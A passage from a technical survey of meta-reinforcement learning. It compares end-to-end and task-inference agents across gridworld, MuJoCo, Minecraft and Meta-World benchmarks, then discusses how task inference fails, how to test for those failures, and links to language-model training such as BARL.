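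In the four task-inference agents, the summary is the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and the policy's gradient does not reach the network that produces this summary. RNN+HN and VI+HN are the cleanest comparison because both have a recurrent network and a hypernetwork and differ mainly in the training signal.

Beck and colleagues tried five learning rates for each agent, with three runs per rate, and reported results for the best one. For settings they did not tune, they used values that favoured the existing task-inference methods. They counted the steps spent training an informed policy toward the agent's total. Task inference required one extra setting, the length of this pre-training, which they tuned once, on a gridworld. TI++HN did best when pre-training took up 2.4% of the steps, although the informed policy needed about five times as long to learn its tasks fully. For TI, a random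 transformation of the label worked about as well as one learned in pre-training.

The study used three gridworlds. The first was the VariBAD gridworld, with 25 cells and a hidden goal. The second was the version that shows the goal only at the first step of each episode, which Beck and colleagues designed to favour task inference. In the third, the reward at every step depended on the distance to the goal, so the agent could move up or right as long as the reward kept rising. RNN+HN learned fastest and reached the highest final return in all three, including the second. TI++HN was the best of the task-inference agents.

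Results on the four MuJoCo domains were more mixed. RNN+HN performed best by a wide margin where a simulated cheetah or ant had to run forwards or backwards, and narrowly where the cheetah had to match an unknown speed. On Walker, where tasks differ in 65 physical coefficients, TI Naive reached a slightly higher final return and TI learned slightly faster. Beck and colleagues had expected task inference to do well on Walker because there is so much to identify. However, TI and TI Naive were among the worst agents on the cheetah direction task and the gridworlds, so neither was a good general choice.

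The last of the main tests was in Minecraft. The agent saw a red or green signal, then walked through 16 rooms. In each room it had to pass a column on the left or right, depending on the column's material. Each correct pass earned 0.1, for a maximum of 1.6. At the end, the agent had to turn left or right according to the signal, earning 4 if correct and −3 if wrong. With two episodes per task, an agent that forgot the signal could still guess in the first episode and use the reward to choose correctly in the second.

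The comparison here covers only RNN+HN and VI+HN, with four runs each, because resources were limited. VI+HN learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably learn the final turn. RNN+HN reliably adapted within two episodes, and one of its runs learned to adapt within one. VI+HN may have done worse because its decoder has to predict everything in the trial, and the signal matters for only a small part of that.

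These results come from few runs, and Beck and colleagues report 68% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the more usual 95% ones. The large gaps on the direction tasks are therefore much better evidence than the small gaps on Walker and the speed task.

A few runs can be misleading on Meta-World's ML10 benchmark. In 2022, Beck, Jackson and colleagues found that VI+HN did better there than RNN+HN. The VI+HN runs scored 12.5, 25.7 and 33.6, averaging 23.9, while the RNN+HN runs scored 11.3, 3.4 and 27.8. When the 2023 study repeated the VI+HN experiment with three new random seeds, the runs scored 32.8, 3.3 and 18.9, averaging 18.4. In a new comparison, RNN+HN succeeded in 17.2% of test attempts and VI+HN in 13.9%, but the results again varied too much to rank the two methods.

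### What the hypernetwork contributes

The plain RNN was a weak baseline across the MuJoCo tasks, as it had been in earlier papers. In this study its policy received only the memory vector, while all the task-inference policies also received the current state directly. For the cheetah, the RNN's memory vector therefore had to encode the exact positions and speeds of the legs as well as what the agent had learned about the task.

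To measure the effect of giving the policy the state directly, Beck and colleagues built RNN+S, a plain recurrent agent with that added input. RNN+S generally did better than RNN. RNN+HN matched RNN+S on the ant direction and cheetah speed tasks and beat it in the other gridworld and MuJoCo domains, so both the direct input and the hypernetwork helped. Researchers who compare a plain RNN with a task-inference agent that receives the state directly can easily credit task inference with an advantage that comes from the policy's input.

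Hypernetworks also need careful initialisation. The version that worked starts with the final layer's weights at zero and its biases nonzero, so at first it outputs the same policy for every history. Training then gradually makes the policy depend on the history. With a standard initialisation, the hypernetwork did much worse on Walker. That hypernetwork and the plain RNN were the two worst agents there, and also the most sensitive to small changes in the summary of the history. Beck and colleagues suggest that low sensitivity keeps training stable, but they call this analysis preliminary.

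### Training on both signals, and predicting a policy's weights

Beck and colleagues also trained the summary on both return and task labels, by adding a task-inference loss to the end-to-end agent on the first gridworld. With or without a hypernetwork, every combination did worse than training on return alone but better than training on task inference alone. Changing the weight of the task-inference loss from 10% to 50% made little difference.

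This result fits Humplik and colleagues' finding that an agent did better with a separate belief network than with a label loss on its policy's own layers. But the result comes from one small domain, where training on return alone was already enough to learn a good search. It doesn't show that an extra loss would hurt on a problem like Kuo and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, where training on reward alone failed and training the memory on prediction succeeded.

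Another variant, BI++HN, predicts a policy instead of a task. First, an informed agent learns a hypernetwork that turns the task label into a policy's weights. The network that reads the history then learns to predict those weights, and the agent's own policy uses the resulting summary of the history. On the gridworld, BI++HN worked about as well as TI++HN but needed much more compute, because its target is a complete set of network weights instead of a short vector.

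When an agent predicts a policy's weights, those weights still belong to an informed policy, one that is given the task. In the two-door example, an informed policy would never read the sign, so the agent would still have to learn from return to read it.

### Separating the architecture from the objective

Task-inference methods have a different training signal from end-to-end ones, and many, such as PEARL, also summarise the history with a network that ignores the order of transitions. If an agent with both differences outperforms an end-to-end one, either could be the reason. The 2023 study kept the recurrent network and varied the training signal. *SplAgger* instead trains every agent end to end, gives each one a hypernetwork, and varies how the agent summarises the history. A gain from ignoring order in this experiment cannot come from a task-inference objective, because no agent in the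 main comparison has one.

The simplest order-independent agent encodes each transition separately and averages the encodings. Another multiplies Gaussians as PEARL does, but draws a new sample at every step instead of once per episode. The paper's own design, also called SplAgger, combines both kinds of summary. A recurrent network reads the transitions in order, and half of its output goes straight to the hypernetwork. The other half passes through a running maximum, which keeps the highest value each number has reached so far in the trial.

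The running maximum is useful when the agent needs information from much earlier, because a maximum, like an average, gives early and late transitions the same influence on the final summary. *SplAgger* shows that in a recurrent network, an early transition has much less influence than a recent one.

Two memory tests, the Minecraft test and a corridor test, confirmed the advantage. In the corridor test, the agent saw a signal, passed through a 100-step corridor with random noise in its observations, and then had to open the matching door. SplAgger learned fastest on both tests. The averaging agent learned the best policy on both within the allotted steps, though it took much longer than SplAgger in the corridor. The recurrent agent did not learn the best policy on either. The PEARL-style agent also failed both tests even though it ignores order, as the averaging agent does, so order-independence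 alone is not enough. On Walker, all the summaries did about equally well, as expected when the agent has little to remember for long.

Ignoring order slowed learning in the Planning Game. The agent moves on a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around, and each task arranges the nine states differently. The agent sees which state is the goal, and the goal changes several times per episode. The best policy is to learn where every state is and then go straight to each new goal. This requires no memory of order, yet an agent with only a running maximum learned more slowly than SplAgger or the recurrent agent, though it eventually reached a similar return.

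The reason is that agents find an easier policy on the way to the best one. The easier policy is to search the whole grid again for each new goal, so an agent must know how far it has got in the current search. A maximum can record that the agent reached a goal at some point, but not that it has just done so. The agents' behaviour showed that SplAgger learned this inferior policy early in training and then improved on it. The theorem about order-independence concerns the best policy, but an agent also needs to be able to represent the worse policies it passes through while learning.

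The type of order-independent summary also matters. In the two-door example, suppose the network records +1 for each reading of "A" and −1 for each "B". An agent can calculate the belief from the sum of these numbers, but not from their average unless it also knows the number of readings. The average is +1 after one "A" and also after two, although the beliefs are 0.931 and 0.992. If the network instead gives each letter its own marker and takes the maximum of each marker over the readings, the summary shows only which letters have appeared. It is then the same after "A", "B" as after "A", "A", "B", although the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.931.

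*SplAgger* tests this difference with two more mazes. In the first, the agent has to remember whether two signals agreed. This suits a maximum, and an agent using a plain average did not learn the best policy in time. In the second, the task determines whether an indicator is +1 with probability 0.5 or 0.7, so the agent has to estimate a frequency. An agent using only a maximum learned this more slowly than one using an average, but the difference almost disappeared when each method was combined with a recurrent network, as in SplAgger.

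The experiments provide less evidence about combining an order-independent summary with a task-inference objective, because the researchers tested only one such agent. They trained its PEARL-style summary to predict states and rewards, as VariBAD does. The agent did slightly better than one with the same summary trained on return, but worse than SplAgger.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, also trained on return. Their agent, ECET, has two levels. The first summarises a sample of transitions from each episode, and the second combines the summaries. This saves a lot of computation, because a transformer compares every item in its input with every other. With 10 episodes and 20 transitions from each, a single transformer would make 40,000 comparisons, whereas the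 two levels together make 4,100.

ECET had higher success rates on both ML10 and ML45 than RL², PEARL, VariBAD, MAML and two earlier transformer agents, TrMRL and AMAGO. Its success rate on the test tasks was about 35% on ML10 and 40% on ML45, compared with over 80% and 60% on the training tasks. VariBAD still did well on the MuJoCo running tasks. Shala and colleagues also found that ECET did worse when its second level received the order of the episodes, although its first level uses the order of transitions within an episode. Like SplAgger, the better version of ECET used order in one part of the network and ignored it in another.

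In You and Kurniawati's experiments, by contrast, the task-inference method GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on the same two benchmarks. The order of the methods is less clear from their average ranks on the test tasks, where lower is better.

| Method | Route | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | Task inference | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | Gradient steps | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| ECET | End-to-end | 2.54 | 2.72 |
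| RL² | End-to-end | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | End-to-end | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | End-to-end | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | Task inference | 3.94 | 3.83 |

The two task-inference methods are near opposite ends of the table, and all the end-to-end methods are between them or level with VariBAD. So the differences within each route are larger than any consistent difference between the routes. The order also changes from task to task. GLiBRL had the best average rank at closing a door (1.48, against 4.38 for ECET), but ECET did better at sweeping an object into a hole (1.38, against 4.43 for GLiBRL). On the shelf-placing task, five of the seven methods had the same average rank, probably because none of them succeeded.

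This comparison was less controlled than the 2023 study. You and Kurniawati ran GLiBRL, MAML, RL² and VariBAD themselves but took the results for the three transformers from Shala and colleagues. They had to write their own Meta-World version of VariBAD because the official code did not include one. Neither paper tested a recurrent hypernetwork, the strongest agent from the 2023 study, so these experiments do not compare it with the strongest agents of 2025 and 2026.

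None of these comparisons includes the largest end-to-end systems. Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line of memory-based agents from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. They say that distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an earlier one, and automatic selection of training tasks were important to scaling it up. In *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck notes that large transformers have needed both techniques for stable training. A method with a simple objective can therefore still require a complicated training process.

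### Choosing a route

A recurrent hypernetwork trained on return is a sensible first choice. It needs no labels, decoder or pre-training, and it matched or beat task inference almost everywhere in the comparison that tuned the methods most evenly. For some problems, there are good reasons to choose another method.

A task label is most useful when it contains what the policy needs and little else, although an informed policy can learn to filter out irrelevant details. Labels are worth trying when reward is rare and the agent has to remember a lot, as in Humplik and colleagues' Numpad task, which the 2023 study did not include. They may also help a little when tasks differ in many ways, judging by the results on Walker.

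Which route works better depends partly on the number and variety of tasks. If there are only a few possible tasks and the designer knows their probabilities, the agent can compute the exact posterior over tasks and needs no network to estimate it. With many similar tasks, either route can work, but a task's index becomes a poor label for it. Neither route is reliable on tasks unlike those in training. Beck points out that a robot cook trained end to end that has never seen a stove is unlikely to learn to use one, whereas a robot that learns by gradient steps still could, given enough data. That robot might touch a hot stove several times before it learned not to, so gradient methods suit problems where early mistakes do little harm.

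Task inference can save the most work when the agent identifies the task almost at once, because it can then reuse much of what an informed policy has learned. Reuse is harder if the agent first has to explore to find out what the task is. For example, when the goal could be anywhere on a circle, an agent that has seen nothing may estimate that the goal is at the centre, the average of all the possible positions. No training task has its goal there, so the informed policy has never learned what to do with that input. Beck's remedies are to train the shared policy on uncertain estimates as well, or to use the informed policy only as a starting point.

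An explicit belief can also help when the hard part is discovering a good search plan during training. HyperX gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar combinations of state and belief. An end-to-end agent has a memory but no separate belief from which to calculate this bonus.

Task inference is the natural choice if an engineer or another program needs to know what the agent believes. In the two-door example, a controller could stop the agent from opening a door until the probability of one task reaches 0.99. With an end-to-end agent, an engineer would have to train a second network to extract the belief from the agent's memory, and would still need to check that the agent acts on that belief.

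**Compute and data.** The recurrent hypernetwork has fewer settings to tune, and each setting multiplies the number of experiments. Tuning only the learning rate in the 2023 study's main comparisons took about 630 experiments and 5,400 hours of GPU time. If simulation takes most of the computing time, methods that can learn from old data, such as GLiBRL and PEARL, have an advantage. You and Kurniawati argue that agents whose summaries depend on order cannot easily learn from old data, but Beck calls such training straightforward for end-to-end agents and cites several that use it. At test time, a recurrent network or SplAgger does the same amount of work at every step, while a standard transformer does more as the history grows. This difference can decide which method to use on a robot with a small onboard computer and a long trial.

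## How task inference fails, and how to test for it

A task-inference agent acts on its belief about the task, so a wrong belief leads to wrong actions even if the policy is perfect. The belief can go wrong because of the training data, the choice of training tasks, the approximation, or a change in the task. An agent can have a good average return despite any of these faults, so each needs its own test.

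### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Suppose a network is trained to continue the logs of an expert who knew the task and always opened the good door. The expert's choice of door is evidence about the task, but the network's own choice is not. The network can't distinguish the two, so as soon as it opens a door, it predicts with certainty that the door is the good one.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They explain it with two boxes, one of which holds a prize and the other a frog. The mistaken and the correct belief after action $a$ and reward $r$ differ in one factor:

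$$p_{\text{mistaken}}(M) \propto p(M)\,\pi_M(a)\,P_M(r \mid a), \qquad p_{\text{correct}}(M) \propto p(M)\,P_M(r \mid a),$$

where $\pi_M$ is the expert's policy for task $M$. The correct version treats the agent's action as an intervention, which tells the agent nothing about the task until it has an effect.

When rewards are noisy, an agent that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's can become more and more confident in a wrong arm. In a bandit with five arms, the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the agent pulls an arm and gets no reward, the odds that this arm rather than a particular other arm is the best should fall to a third of their previous value. The mistaken agent also multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$, so they double.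 Every pull therefore makes it more confident in the arm, even when it gets no reward. In one of three runs with this mistake, the agent pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, although the arm gave a reward only five times. Another run also settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with the correct update ended mostly on the best one.

To prevent this, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the agent takes its own action, and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The expert's action is used in the log loss, but only the agent's action enters the history, so the agent learns about the task only from the effects of its actions. As with DPT, the result is posterior sampling.

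This method needs an expert who can answer during training. More logs can't replace the expert, because if the agent opens the right door where the logged expert opened the left, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Any log in which the expert opened the right door comes from the other task. The confusion does little harm, however, if the agent's observations soon reveal the task.

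Task labels do not solve the problem either. A belief network trained on labelled expert logs learns that the expert's choice of door reveals the task. Humplik and colleagues avoid this because their derivation assumes a policy that does not depend on the task. A simple test is to check that the belief just before the agent acts equals the belief just after, before any result arrives.

### Logs that cannot tell tasks apart

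Expert logs of the two-door example are also flawed because they never contain a reward of −3. A single task in which both doors give a reward of +1 would be consistent with every log, so a network can fit them all without learning that there are two tasks. Leaving out the expert's action probabilities doesn't fix this, because the update also requires the rewards behind the wrong door.

*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* calls this problem *MDP ambiguity*. The paper trains a meta-RL agent on the logs of ordinary agents that each learned one task. On the semicircle, each of those agents learned to run to its own goal. The meta-RL agent then inferred that the goal was wherever it first reached the arc.

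The logs are sufficient if, for every pair of tasks, both tasks' logs include the same state and action for which the rewards or transitions differ. A designer can check this before training, and can meet this condition with *policy replaying*. In each task, this method runs policies chosen at random from those for all the training tasks. The expert for task B then sometimes acts in task A, opens the right door and gets −3. Replaying also prevents self-delusion, because the choice of policy no longer depends on the task.

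If the logs already exist, the designer can relabel them, provided that the tasks differ only in their rewards and the designer knows the reward functions. The designer copies a log from one task and replaces its rewards with those that another task would have given for the same states and actions. BOReL, the paper's method, combines these fixes with a version of VariBAD that learns from stored data.

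The fixes helped most where the evidence about the task was in one place, such as a goal on the semicircle or the only exit from a round room. They made little difference where almost every step was informative, such as when a cheetah had to match an unknown speed. With relabelling, BOReL learned to search along the arc, even though the agents that generated its data had mostly run straight to their goals. It also did better than PEARL, which could collect its own data.

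On the semicircle task with a four-legged robot, varying where the logged agents started helped BOReL more than adding a learning algorithm designed for fixed data. BOReL's return was 171.8 when the agents had started from all over the area and 99.2 when they had always started from one place. Adding the algorithm raised these returns only to 176.0 and 112.4.

### Too few training tasks, or the wrong ones

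Even with perfect data from each training task, the agent has only seen a sample of tasks. If seven out of ten training tasks are task A, it learns a prior of 0.7 for task A instead of 0.6. It then opens the left door immediately and earns 1.4 instead of 1.6. The chance of drawing task A at least seven times in a sample of ten is 38%, while the chance of drawing it at least 650 times in a sample of 1,000 is below 0.1%.

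Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, bound the loss from a wrong prior. Let $f$ be the true prior, $\hat f$ the estimate, $C$ the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and $T$ the number of steps. Changing the prior from $f$ to $\hat f$ changes the expected return of any policy by at most $CT\|f - \hat f\|_1$, where the last factor is the total absolute difference between the two priors. The policy that is best under $\hat f$ may look better than it is by this amount, and the truly best policy may look worse by the same amount. The regret is therefore at most

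$$2\,C\,T\,\|f - \hat f\|_1.$$

With an estimate of 0.7 in the two-door example, the bound is $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 0.2 = 3.6$, far more than the actual loss of 0.2. The bound is more useful for showing how the number of tasks needed grows.

For a continuous family, such as goals on a semicircle, Rimon and colleagues estimate the prior by averaging small Gaussians, one centered on each training task. With $n$ tasks, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n / n)^{\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}$, where $d$ is the number of task parameters and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures the smoothness of the prior. If $\alpha = 1$ and we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes 8 times as many tasks with one parameter and 4,096 times as many with ten. If tasks with many parameters vary in only a few directions, a similar bound holds with the number of directions in place of $d$.

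Rimon and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound for learning a policy directly from histories. In the earlier bound, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of tasks, however many parameters the tasks have, but the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the trial. It also requires that anything possible in one task be possible in all of them. The two-door tasks violate this requirement, since the left door gives a reward of +1 only in task A.

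The same smoothing can help a neural network. VariBAD Dream fits Gaussians around the encoder's outputs at the end of training episodes, samples imaginary tasks from the resulting distribution, and uses the decoder to generate their rewards and transitions. Rimon and colleagues tested it on 50 new goals on the semicircle. With 40 training goals, plain VariBAD was already nearly optimal. With 20 or 30, the imaginary tasks gave a modest improvement, and with 10, both methods failed. To check whether a system has enough training tasks, one can train it on increasing numbers of them and see whether its return on held-out tasks catches up with its return on training tasks.

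More tasks of the same kind don't help with a task outside the family. Suppose both doors give −3 in a task C that the prior leaves out. An agent that opens the left door and gets −3 assigns probability 1 to task B. It then opens the right door and gets another −3, an outcome to which it had assigned zero probability. A run of observations with very low predicted probabilities therefore suggests that no task in the family fits. High prediction error in a decoder can suggest the same thing.

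### Collapsed and overconfident beliefs

Posterior collapse can affect all of VariBAD's latent vector $m$ or only some of its components. A collapsed component's posterior equals its prior after every history, so the component carries no information about the task.

*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) describes a quick test, which is to measure the KL divergence from the prior separately for each component. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and a standard Gaussian prior, this is

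$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

If a component's divergence stays at zero after long and varied histories, that component has collapsed. This need not matter, since the two-door example needs only one of the five components of $m$. The total divergence across components matters more. One reading of the sign gives 0.51 bits of information about the task, so if the total after one reading averages less than that, the encoder's output must have lost some of the information.

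In PEARL, collapsed components make it harder to identify tasks. The same paper adds a layer of radial basis functions, which respond most strongly to values near learned centres, and reports that this helped more than using a larger network. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) addresses the same fault in models of single tasks. Training starts with altered weights on the terms of the objective, including one that encourages the encoder to use the whole latent space, and gradually returns to the ordinary lower bound. GLiBRL, designed by You and Kurniawati, has no encoder, partly to avoid this fault.

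A belief can also be too narrow. De Vries, He and colleagues tested this in recurrent agents that have no explicit belief (*Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, 2025). They treated the memory vector as the centre of a Gaussian and estimated the Gaussian's width from how sensitive the network's output is to that vector. This *Laplace approximation* needs no retraining. The Gaussians were narrow but did not settle as more data arrived, so the agents behaved as if confident in estimates that kept changing. The width is approximate, but several versions of the approximation gave similar results.

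The more confident an exact belief is, the less it can change on average. With two tasks, the expected squared change in the belief $b$ equals the expected fall in $b(1-b)$. In the two-door example, $b(1-b)$ starts at 0.24 and averages 0.089 after one reading, so the squared change averages the difference, 0.151. Because $b(1-b)$ can't fall below zero, the squared changes over a whole trial can add up to no more than 0.24 on average. If an agent's beliefs move more than this on average, they are wrong, and we can check this without knowing the true tasks.

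Some of the error may come from using one network for every history. To measure this *amortisation gap*, one can optimise the mean and variance directly for a single history and see how much the lower bound rises. A large rise means that the encoder needs more capacity or training. If the bound barely rises but the beliefs are still poor, the error has another cause, such as the Gaussian form of the beliefs.

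### Tasks that change

Suppose the good door changes sides with probability 0.1 after each move. An agent that assumes a fixed task becomes certain after opening one door and can never change its mind. The exact belief needs one more step after each Bayesian update, in which the agent allows for a possible change:

$$b'(M') = \sum_M b(M)\,T(M' \mid M),$$

where $T(M' \mid M)$ is the probability that task $M$ turns into $M'$. Opening a door then gives a belief of 0.9 for the next move instead of 1. The agent also recovers quickly from old evidence. After a long run of "A" readings, one "B" takes the belief in task A down to 0.47 and a second to 0.09. With a fixed-task update, ten readings of "A" would take ten of "B" to cancel.

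*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) tested VariBAD in a gridworld where the reward moved between two visible goals. VariBAD found the first goal and got stuck there after the reward moved. The paper's method, also called DynaMITE-RL, changes VariBAD in three ways. It estimates when the task changes and bases the new belief on the old one. Its decoder predicts only the steps that belong to the current task. A "consistency" term penalises beliefs that move away from the final belief for the same task.

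The consistency term assumes that new observations can only add information about a fixed task. This is true on average, but conflicting readings can temporarily move an exact belief the wrong way. The term may therefore make beliefs too steady, although it raised returns in the experiments. The table gives average returns for agents trained on stored data. In the last column, a robot arm had to scratch an itch that moved along a person's arm.

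| Agent | Gridworld | Cheetah speed | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOReL | 31.4 | −354.0 | 72.5 |
| DynaMITE-RL without a model of the changes | 33.4 | −342.0 | 74.1 |
| DynaMITE-RL without the consistency term | 38.2 | −212.0 | 105.8 |
| DynaMITE-RL | 41.8 | −156.0 | 225.5 |
| Agent that receives the goal | 44.6 | −132.2 | 245.3 |

Modelling the changes made the largest difference. DynaMITE-RL came close to the informed agent even though the stored data came from a policy that knew the goal, and such data can cause self-delusion. Liang and colleagues also varied how often the cheetah's target speed changed, a test that can be applied to any system. VariBAD's return dropped sharply as changes became more frequent, while DynaMITE-RL's dropped less. When the target changed at every step, the two did about equally well.

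During training, DynaMITE-RL learns the pattern in which tasks change. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) presents TRIO, a method for cases where that pattern is unknown until the agent is in use. TRIO trains the inference network and the policy under many priors. In use, it fits a curve to its estimates of past tasks to predict the next one, then uses the prediction and its uncertainty as the new prior.

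One test of TRIO used a minigolf game in which the friction of the ground changed over time. The agent lost 1 point if the ball stopped short and 100 if it went past the hole. When friction followed a smooth cycle, the version of TRIO whose policy takes the whole belief as input did as well as an agent given the correct prior. When friction rose slowly and dropped suddenly after repairs to the course, TRIO hit the ball too hard and needed a few episodes to recover. A version that used posterior sampling did much worse on the smooth cycle, because at low friction even tiny errors in the estimate sent the ball past the hole.

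### Rare errors behind a good average

With the original rewards, the Bayes-optimal policy for the two doors opens the wrong door in 10% of trials and earns an average return of 1.6. Reading the sign twice and opening a door only if the readings agree cuts the error rate to 1%, but lowers the return to 0.78. If opening the wrong door represents a fall down the stairs, the second policy may be better even though its average return is lower.

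One answer is to make the penalty larger, but the designer may not know how large it should be. Another is to limit the expected total cost of a trial, which still lets an agent offset a violation in one place with good behaviour elsewhere. Li and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. Because this depends on what the agent knows, they define it for the state and the belief together:

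$$Q_h(s, b, a) = (1 - \gamma_h)\,g(s) + \gamma_h\,g(s)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_h(s', b', a')\Big].$$

Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the agent observes that its current state is safe and 0 otherwise. If the episode ended with probability $1 - \gamma_h$ after each step, $Q_h$ would be the highest achievable probability of reaching the end without a violation. The discount $\gamma_h$ is needed because without it, the zero function would also solve the equation.

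Suppose opening the wrong door counts as unsafe, and the agent may open a door only if the probability that doing so is safe is at least 0.95. After one reading of "A", the probability for the left door is 0.931, so the agent has to read again. After a second "A", the probability is 0.992, and the agent may open the door.

ISDAC trains one policy for return and another for safety. A network called the safety critic estimates $Q_h$. If the estimate for the first policy's action is below the threshold, the agent takes the second policy's action instead. The encoder learns from the errors of both the safety critic and the return critic, so its output should include whatever matters for safety.

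Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two cheetah tasks with a speed limit, using three runs per method. In one, the cheetah had to run forwards or backwards as fast as it could, and in the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 under a limit of 1.5. PEARL got high returns but often broke the limit. A version of PEARL with a constraint on expected cost broke it less often, but still regularly. ISDAC almost never broke it, and its returns were competitive. When the target speed was above the limit, ISDAC kept the cheetah under the limit, which lowered its return.

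These tests show that the filter works, but not whether safety depends on the belief. The speed limit and the cheetah's body are the same in every task, so a filter that used only the physical state would have enough information. The networks also receive a single task vector drawn from the belief, not the whole belief. In the two-door example, an agent that drew task A could rate the left door as safe before reading the sign. A better test would put a hazard in a different place in each task and count violations during the first steps, when the agent has the least information about the task.

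### Checks for any system

The first test of a new system is to train it on a problem small enough to solve exactly. In the two-door example, its beliefs should match the exact ones, such as 0.931 after one reading of "A". If the agent doesn't represent its beliefs explicitly, one can train a small network, called a probe, to read them from its memory, as Mikulik and colleagues did, and run the same probe on an untrained agent for comparison.

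On larger problems, where nobody can compute the posterior, one can still measure *calibration* by running the agent on many fresh tasks. At the steps where the agent gives some task a probability of about 0.9, that task should be the true one about 90% of the time. For a continuous parameter, the agent's 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. The histories must come from the agent's own policy, because a belief network can be well calibrated on an expert's logs and still become confident in the wrong task when the agent chooses the actions.

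A calibration test alone can't verify task inference. If task A occurs 60% of the time, an agent that ignores the sign and always gives task A a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. But its average log loss after one reading of the sign is 0.673, compared with 0.318 for the exact posterior.

Shuffling whole transitions while leaving the current state in place tests whether the agent's belief about the task wrongly depends on their order. The test applies only if the task is fixed and the state is fully observed. A recurrent network may react badly to a shuffled history simply because the robot never jumps from place to place in its training data. Reordering whole episodes instead avoids most of this problem. The test is uninformative for systems such as GLiBRL, which pass it by construction.

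A final test is to compare the agent's return with those of the informed policy and the Bayes-optimal policy. In the two-door example these are 3 and 1.6, so most of an agent's shortfall from 3 may be unavoidable. A return near 1.4 suggests that the agent acts on the most likely task, and one near 1.08 suggests posterior sampling. With only 100 trials, random variation can easily hide the difference between 1.4 and 1.6, so it is quicker to check whether the agent reads the sign first. On larger problems, the Bayes-optimal return is usually unknown, and the informed policy gives only an upper limit on what an agent can achieve.

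If the return is too low, one can train the same policy network on the exact belief in a small version of the problem. If the return then rises, poor inference was the cause. If it stays low, as it did for the HyperX cheetah without exploration bonuses, the policy has not learned to use the belief.

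## The same choice in training language models

A language model can read a new mathematics problem in full and still not know the answer, just as the agent in the two-door example knows all the rules but not which door is good. Developers who train models to reason or to act as agents therefore face the same choice. They can compute a posterior over what the model doesn't know, or reward good results and let the model learn to explore.

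### A visible problem with a hidden solution

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its type until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the answer, so the game is an ordinary MDP, and the optimal policy is to give the correct label at once. But an agent trained on a limited set of pictures will misjudge some new ones. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed label per picture, so when the label was wrong, it repeated it at every step.

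Suppose the agent's belief is 0.64 for "shirt" and 0.36 for "coat". If it tries "shirt" and then "coat", it makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent without a memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of these beliefs, and makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always says "shirt" never guesses correctly in 36% of cases.

The general form of this problem is the *epistemic POMDP*. It replaces the prior over tasks in the meta-RL POMDP with the posterior $p(M \mid D)$, where $D$ is everything the agent saw in training. If that posterior comes from the right prior, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new problems therefore generally depends on the history, even if the agent observes the full state of each problem. This uncertainty comes from the agent's limited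 experience, so it would shrink with more training, unlike the uncertainty about the two doors.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a rough approximation, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP scored higher than the standard algorithm PPO on new levels of three video games and about the same on a fourth. LEEP's policies depend only on the current state, so they can hedge by randomising between actions but can't rule out wrong guesses after trying them.

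### BARL: a posterior over candidate answers

In a reasoning problem, each candidate answer can stand for one possible task, in which that answer earns the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, use this idea to train language models with the objective of the BAMDP:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_i p(M_i \mid h_t)\, r_{M_i}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the problem plus the reasoning so far, and an action $a_t$ adds the next 128 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Let $q_t(y)$ be the probability that the model would give the answer $y$ if it had to stop reasoning at step $t$. In the task where $y_i$ is correct, the progress reward is $r^i_t = q_{t+1}(y_i) - q_t(y_i)$. The observed reward $r_t$ is the same difference, computed for the true answer.

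For each training problem, the method, BARL, works as follows:

1. The model writes five solutions. Their final answers, together with the true answer, are the candidates.
2. At each step, every candidate gets a weight proportional to
$$q_t(y_i) \prod_{k<t} \exp\big(-\beta\,|r_k - r^i_k|\big).$$
3. BARL estimates how valuable the step would be if each candidate were correct, and averages these values using the weights.
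4. A policy-gradient update makes steps with a high average value more likely.

Suppose the true answer is 12, and a step raises the model's probability for 12 by 0.1 and its probability for 15 by 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, as in the experiments, the product for 15 falls to $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, while the product for 12 stays at 1. A candidate the model favours loses weight if it is inconsistent with the rewards, and training then gives more credit to steps towards other candidates.

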